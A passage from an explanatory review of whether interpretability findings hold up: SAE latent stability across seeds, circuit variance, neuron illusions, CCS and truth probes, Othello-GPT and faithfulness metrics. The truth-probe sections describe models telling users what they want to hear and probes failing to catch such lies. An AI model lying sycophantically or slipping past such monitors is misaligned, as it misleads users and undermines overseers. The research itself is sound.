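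The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for most latents. But the meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size, which is good evidence that large dictionaries contain compounds of what small ones keep separate. This overturns the conjecture for the SAEs tested. It also shows that agreement between seeds isn't enough, since these SAEs agreed well with others of their own size. If the sparsity penalty favors a "blue square" latent, that latent may appear in every run.

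### Ninety-six runs

Paulo and Belrose mostly asked what fraction of a dictionary was shared. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, and chose one run as the anchor. For latent $i$ in the anchor, with decoder direction $e_i^{(0)}$, the estimated reappearance probability is

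$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The maximum is the similarity to the nearest latent in run $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if that similarity is high enough and 0 otherwise. For example, if there were five other runs and the best similarities were 0.91, 0.88, 0.64, 0.95 and 0.73, four would pass and $\hat p_i$ would be 0.8. In the experiment, $N$ was 95. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ was at least 0.95, which requires a match in 91 or more runs, and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which allows no more than four.

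The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Roughly half of the latents were stable (45% or 52%, depending on the table), 8–10% were unstable, and the rest were in between. These figures aren't directly comparable with the lower 30% and 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and didn't require the encoder directions to match.

They then tested how much the unstable latents matter. To make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly increased GPT-2's error in predicting the next token. Removing the stable latents did much more damage, even though far fewer were removed.

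The two groups also represent different things. Many unstable latents respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while a typical stable latent responds to "so as to" and similar phrases that express purpose. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for the unstable group and 11.3% for the stable group. In a test on only 100 latents, GPT-5 classified them as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

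### Different directions, same subspace

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many possible ways to describe something real. Suppose three latents in one run point along three perpendicular axes. Another run could learn these three directions instead, written in terms of those axes:

$$\tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1).$$

They are also perpendicular and have length 1. Each has a similarity of 0.67 with two of the original directions and −0.33 with the third, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the latents match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so any vector in it is a combination of the directions in either set.

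Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. Their effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses) was about 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable latents in one run worked almost as well on another.

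The unstable latents spread over roughly 450–500 dimensions, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of an average direction. Overlap between subspaces this large is therefore weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds chance. The classifier is more convincing, because it could not transfer between runs unless the unstable latents lay in similar places.

An artificial example shows that the mechanism can produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the 80 in almost every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, though the plane itself was recognisably similar across runs. The 20 features were real and had definite directions, but the SAEs failed to identify them individually. Gerasimov and colleagues note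 that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model has the same origin.

These results restore some confidence in SAE latents, although Paulo and Belrose's finding that an SAE doesn't produce a unique list of features still stands. More training doesn't seem to make the list unique, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens. Despite the low overlap, many latents are not accidents of the seed. About half of them came back in nearly every run, they carried most of the information that GPT-2 used, and the stable group collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. So a claim about one latent needs evidence that the latent recurs, but a claim about the region of activation space it lies in may survive a change of seed. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve differential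 equations. Matched latents had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across SAE seeds, but a measure of where the causal effects were concentrated stayed stable when the underlying networks were retrained.

Stability can come at a cost, as this selection from Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 shows.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
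|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 | 52.2 |

The standard SAE was by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction, which supports Paulo and Belrose's side of the dispute with Song and colleagues. This trade-off between stability and reconstruction may be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it lost almost no explained variance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder, which estimates all the latents in one quick step, with a separate optimisation for each input. This made dictionaries considerably more consistent across seeds, so the encoder's poor estimates probably cause at least some of the instability.

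### Circuits from resampled prompts

The same question applies to circuits, with the sample of prompts in place of the seed. Automated methods score every connection, or *edge*, between two components by how much it matters to the output. They average the scores over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and ask how much it would change with a different sample.

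They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges each, with 14 in common, score 14/26, or 0.54. To vary the sample, they used the *bootstrap*, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times for each task. They also tried newly generated prompts and, for two of the three tasks, paraphrases.

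The average index was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. These averages hide large differences between models:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |
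| Choosing a later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |

For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, every sample gave the same circuit. The low average comes mostly from the Llama models, whose bootstrap figures are hard to interpret. New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the old ones did, though one would expect them to change the circuits at least as much. On the indirect object task, Llama's bootstrap circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts. Something other than the sampling may have differed between the two experiments, and we learn little from the instability of circuits that reproduce the model so badly.

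The results for changes of method are clearer. Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the scoring formula, the way of averaging, and the values that replace the activations outside the circuit. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, similarity to a reference circuit fell as low as 0.071 on the indirect object task. The two circuits had nine and six edges and shared one, out of 14 distinct edges in total. The low figure partly reflects the circuits' small size, since replacing one edge out of six already lowers similarity from 1 to 0.71.

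On the task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges whose output differed from the model's on 19% of inputs. Another produced a circuit of 10 edges whose output differed on 20%. The circuits shared only three edges, but their error rates were so similar that a researcher could not have used a faithfulness test to decide which to believe. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from non-identifiability, where rival explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of the variation they found could come from small samples or crude approximations, and better methods might remove it.

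There are signs of a stable core here too. Across 330 GPT-2 circuits found with varied settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise according to how often they survive changes of setting. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component of an image classifier only if its estimated probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold, and reports highly stable circuits across 40 seeds. They are stable partly because the method leaves out borderline components. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a simpler standard, an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the five cases in the table, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 meets it.

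Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied that the variation has more than one cause. The scoring method that Méloux and colleagues mainly used moves the input gradually from one prompt to another and gives each step equal weight, even if an activation changes mostly in a single step. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each step by how much the activation changed. When they resampled the prompts, their circuits overlapped at least as much as those found with equal weights, with comparable faithfulness, so some of the instability was due to the scoring.

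Circuits still depended on wording after the scoring improved. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2's subject–verb task, the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and almost not at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues could still have found high similarity between paraphrases if their circuits averaged over a similar mix of templates each time. Such an average can be stable without describing any single mechanism in the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since a task can be worded in countless ways. Their evidence comes only from small models and a few tasks, but anyone who claims to have found "the circuit" for subject–verb agreement should at least say which sentences it covers.

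## Repeating the analysis on different data or with different labels

In GPT-2's subject–verb task, changing the sentence template changed the circuit. Those templates all came from one small family of artificial sentences, and many interpretability findings rest on similarly narrow samples. Researchers can test whether a finding depends on the sample by applying the same method to the same network with a different kind of text. They can also keep the text and change the labels, because a probe trained on the wrong categories may miss something that the network represents.

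### One neuron with three meanings

Researchers usually interpret a neuron the way they interpret an SAE latent, by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in BERT's final layer, and their first results looked excellent. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton.

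They then ran the same network on other text. The top Wikipedia sentences for neuron 221 began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. The top sentences from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each of the three lists would have been convincing on its own.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did (27 of 33 sets), so a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron itself is a meaningful unit.

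Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of the data. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and a linear classifier could usually tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from. The top ten sentences for a neuron come from the edge of the region farthest along the neuron's direction. They often share a topic because neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be about similar things.

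As a rough analogy, suppose a neuron measures how far north a town lies. Italy's northernmost towns are German-speaking Alpine villages, and Norway's are Arctic fishing ports. Someone who saw only the Italian towns might conclude that the neuron detects German speakers, and could not tell from either group that it measures latitude.

To look for meanings that hold in all four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether a given word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, from each group to the next. By chance this should happen for 2/5!, or about 1.7%, of neuron–word pairs. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single collection but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far above chance, which would give less than one pair in ten million if the collections were independent. So some directions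 do have a general meaning, but the words involved were mostly ones like "can", "is" and "that", rather than words about a topic such as songs.

The annotators contributed to the illusion too. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25.

These results overturned the researchers' own pilot study, so the error was never published as a finding. They apply most directly to whole sentences, because Bolukbasi and colleagues used one set of activations per sentence, and a neuron might have a clearer meaning when studied word by word. The question of which texts an interpretation is based on still comes up. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised it with Goodfire, an interpretability company that had recently argued that most neurons are interpretable. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts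 and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar input

Researchers may also simplify a network before interpreting it, and the simplification can depend on the data in the same way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. A head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each available position, and draws mostly on the positions that match best. Researchers often keep only the few directions along which these vectors vary most and interpret those. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified vectors back into the network and checked whether its predictions stayed the same.

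One study used small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the type of its opening bracket, out of 20 types. On bracket patterns familiar from training, a simplified version of the network with only four dimensions reproduced nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new patterns, the simplified version diverged considerably from the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate. Anyone who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

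Another simplification, which forced the head to draw only on the single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It reproduced the original's results on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was about 75% accurate.

The first failure probably happened because the directions with the most variation carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, which may be enough for easy strings. Finer distinctions account for little of the variation on familiar data, so the simplification discards them, even though harder strings require them.

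The problem also appeared in larger models trained to predict Java code one character at a time. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. Its agreement with the simplified version on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Friedman and colleagues found no such gap for Java with deeper nesting, so not every change of data causes the problem.

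They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of these gaps. That helps only if the researcher knows which variation to include, and one reason to interpret a network is to predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

### Contrast-consistent search

The choice of data matters especially for lie detection. If a model's activations contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones, a probe might detect when the model outputs a statement that its activations represent as false. But training an ordinary probe requires labelled examples, and people can't label questions whose answers they don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that doesn't need labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

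CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and $x^-$ ("Are cats mammals? No"). It records the activations for both and subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the final word itself is no longer the main difference. It then trains a linear probe $p$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

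The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Alone, this term would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes one of the two outputs towards 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They acknowledged that the drop might be due to the unfamiliar format, since correctly answered questions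 had a similar effect.

The argument for interpreting these results as knowledge was that truth has a consistency that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this is wrong. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, for example whether it has an even number of words, and let $h$ be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has a loss of

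$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0.$$

No probe can do better, so the objective favours truth no more than it favours the number of words.

The proof does not show whether a linear probe can express such a property or whether training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with film reviews and the language model Chinchilla. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and in many training runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompts included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", CCS classified them by Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

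These prompts are contrived. The one with Alice describes her as an expert whom everyone copies, and a model trained to follow instructions needed an even more emphatic version. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the label at the end. A subtler prompt showed Alice deliberately misclassifying companies because she dislikes capitalism, without giving her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, then misclassified companies as she did.

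CCS apparently finds whichever feature is most prominent after subtracting the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says the method implicitly assumes that this feature is knowledge. CCS was accurate on ordinary prompts in both papers, so the assumption often holds. The claim that consistency picks out knowledge is overturned, but a narrower version of the result that unlabelled activations can yield good answers still holds.

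Burns and colleagues already had evidence against that claim. They had also tested a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It scored 70.1%, 1.1 points below CCS. They reasonably took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature, but it also meant that the consistency objective added very little.

### Truth probes on new kinds of falsehood

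Probes trained with labels avoid this problem, but the labels may be predictable from the text's wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how often this happens by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without a language model. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this baseline keeps the real labels and removes the network.

Garg applied it to several influential studies. Chen and colleagues had reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. The text classifier reached 92–98%, because other language models had written the conversations to display those attributes. We therefore can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether the chatbot represents its user. The evidence that language models represent a map of the world held up better. The spelling of place names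 explained 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, but the published probes explained most of the rest. Within New York City, however, spelling alone did about as well as the best probe, probably because the names often include boroughs and numbers.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that the difference between true and false statements lies along a linear direction that carries over from one dataset to another. The text classifier scored 97–99% on their datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's success on those datasets is weak evidence that it detects truth. Transfer between datasets is a better test, because a cue in the wording of one dataset is less likely to help in another.

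| Training data → test data | Text alone (%) | Probe, Llama-2-13B (%) | Probe, Llama-2-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" → Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and negated cities → negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities → negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The top two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect something beyond wording. The other two show how much this depends on the training data. A score of 7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests the probe had learned a cue that marks true statements in one dataset and false ones in the other. Such a cue no longer reliably predicts the label when the training data includes both kinds of statement.

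Later results differ on how well truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they generally failed on new tasks. When it restricted each probe to a few activations, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. *DRIFT* (2026) reports much better transfer between four datasets, with its detector mostly scoring between 0.75 and 0.93 AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

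*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tried to reconcile such findings. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. They then tested the probes on *sycophantic lying*. To collect examples, they asked the model science questions, asked them again with a note from a supposed expert favoring a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 on this test.

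They scored about the same on a dataset in which the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labelled *true* statements as lies in this dataset, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It is hard to call this a failure to generalise, because a probe that has learned to call true statements lies should do worse than chance on data with normal labels.

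The sycophancy result is more worrying, because telling users what they want to hear is a common fault of chatbots. The result may come partly from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the raw version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe may transfer poorly even if a general truth direction exists, because the probe may fail to find it. They trained one probe on all the domains and it did well on each, which shows that those domains share a direction. But its training included examples of every kind of lie in the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch a new kind. Pushing activations along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific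 to one domain increased it. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) supports the view that information about correctness remains in a model's activations when the data changes. Its probes, which predict whether an answer is correct, got worse on unfamiliar tasks, especially when the answers were long. New probes trained on those tasks worked well again, so the relationship between the activations and correctness had changed. This result is less encouraging for monitoring than for science, because nobody can retrain a probe on deceptions they haven't discovered. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), in a review of related work, reports that a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. It also describes probes trained on models that lied when told to. When applied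 to models that lied without instruction, these probes worked on one and failed on another.

The original claim should therefore be narrowed. There is a direction that separates true from false across many kinds of plain statement, but a probe for it isn't a general lie detector.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

Negative findings can also be reversed. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a row of opposing discs changes colour when a player traps it between two of their own. The training data listed only random legal moves, without the board or the rules. Even so, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

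To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27–29% they got on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form.

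*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for the best non-linear probe with the black and white labels.

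A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. Then the colour of the disc is

$$c = m \times t,$$

where +1 means black. If the activations contain $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them, but it can only add them, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product itself. So the non-linear step that Li and colleagues attributed to the network's representation was probably happening in the probe.

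This also explains why the linear probe scored about 75% on black and white. Slightly under half of the squares are empty on average, and emptiness doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the new directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding the relevant direction to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated method and 2.72 with no change to the activations.

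The finding that the representation isn't linear was therefore overturned, but the evidence for the more important finding, that the network represents the board, got stronger. Nanda and colleagues present their work as adding to the original paper, not contradicting it, and Wattenberg worked on both papers. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network and note that the better labels make sense in hindsight. Othello's rules treat the two colours alike, so the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. The core work took only about 20 hours, according to Nanda's first write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*.

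Garg later tested both sets of labels against a baseline that uses only who placed each disc and when, ignoring captures. It scored 80% on the black and white labels, so the 74% scored by Garg's linear probe is not evidence that the network tracks captures. On the "mine" and "yours" labels, the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

How much the network relies on its representation of the board is less clear. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps by a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer version also had a linear representation of the board, but that editing it did not affect the moves as expected. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained Othello models further on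 small sets of examples from new tasks. The models had made legal moves almost 100% of the time, but they did not generalise from these examples according to the state of the board. Li and colleagues' claim that the network represents the board has held up well, but researchers still dispute whether this representation is a "world model" that the network could apply to anything besides predicting the next move.

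## Repeating the intervention in a different way

Nanda and colleagues relied on an intervention to confirm that Othello-GPT uses the directions they had found. But an intervention only shows how a network behaves after the change. It can produce a behavior through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. And if a behavior survives the removal of a component, the network may still normally rely on that component, with another taking over only when it is removed.

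Researchers can check for both kinds of mistake by repeating an intervention with something changed, such as how much of the network they replace or how they measure the result. Several well-known findings have looked quite different after such checks.

### A circuit with spare parts

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In this task, the model completes a sentence that mentions "Mary" once and "John" twice, and the right answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others move that information to the end of the prompt, where it steers a last group, the *name mover heads*, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

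Wang and colleagues measured performance by the *logit difference*, the logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. The full model averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. To test the circuit, they *ablated* every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with something uninformative. They used the head's average output on sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes any sign of which name is repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.

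It also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time with that sentence, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John".

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called the eight strongest of these *backup name mover heads*. Someone who had started with this ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

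Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the problem isn't limited to one task in GPT-2.

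Backup components also make faithfulness a weaker test. If a network can do a task by either of two routes, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. The two performed alike when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87% of the original value.

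A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have been the better account, even though it leaves out more of what Wang and colleagues had found. They reported these results themselves, so their claim that the circuit produces most of the behaviour was already qualified.

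### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The 87% also depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several other reasonable ways and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

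They varied four things in particular:

- *What is ablated.* Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores.
- *The replacement value.* Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
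- *The positions.* The original test allowed each head to work only at the positions in the sentence where the circuit says it matters. Ablating the components outside the circuit at every position, without this distinction, lowered the scores.
- *The order of averaging.* Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores.

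The last choice, whether to average the logit differences before computing a percentage or to average the percentages for each prompt, can change the score substantially. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The real circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, some of which scored tens of thousands of per cent. Percentages that large can occur when the full model's difference is close to zero.

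Some of these choices have a right answer. Researchers who define a circuit by its connections and positions should test those connections at those positions, and Miller and colleagues found it worrying that this test gave a median well over 100%. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the components that produce that information. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that information.

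Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm was known because it had been compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Swapping in an activation from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection doesn't seem to belong to the circuit. Setting the activation to zero breaks the computation, which makes the connection seem to be part of the circuit.

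An earlier study judged three automated methods for finding circuits by using the zero version as the correct answer, although the methods themselves used or approximated swaps between inputs. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the matching version as the correct answer, and had all three methods score connections, all three recovered it perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail on this task largely because the correct answer was based on a different intervention from the one they used.

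Other circuits have strange scores too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models process temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports a faithfulness of 3.48 (348%) for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model.

None of this overturns the indirect-object circuit, because the groups of heads were identified partly from what they attend to and what they copy, and those observations don't depend on the final score. But the "87% faithful" figure depends on both the circuit and the particular ablation used, so the claim has to be narrowed. Such choices also affect which circuit an automated search finds, a further problem that Méloux and colleagues measured.

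### A direction the network never uses

Backup heads can make an important component look useless. Patching can also make a useless one look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with a network of three hidden units that simply outputs its input:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

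The first unit varies with the input, but it is *causally disconnected* because its outgoing weight is 0. The second could affect the output, but it is *dormant* because its value is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from a run on $x' = 5$. Patching the first unit gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1. Patching the second changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. But consider the direction halfway between them, $v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0)$. Patching only the part of the activation along $v$ gives

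$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v = (1,0,1) + \tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0) = (3,\ 2,\ 1).$$

The output is now $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The third unit still holds 1, but a researcher who saw only the output would conclude that $v$ is where the network stores its input. The disconnected unit contributed the difference between the two runs, and the dormant unit turned that difference into a change in the output. Patching both units completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$ again, and the effect disappears.

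Real transformers have plenty of room for this. Besides attention heads, each layer has an *MLP*, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their values to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space are disconnected. The MLP adds the 768 numbers to the *residual stream*, a running total that carries information from layer to layer and lets it bypass any given MLP.

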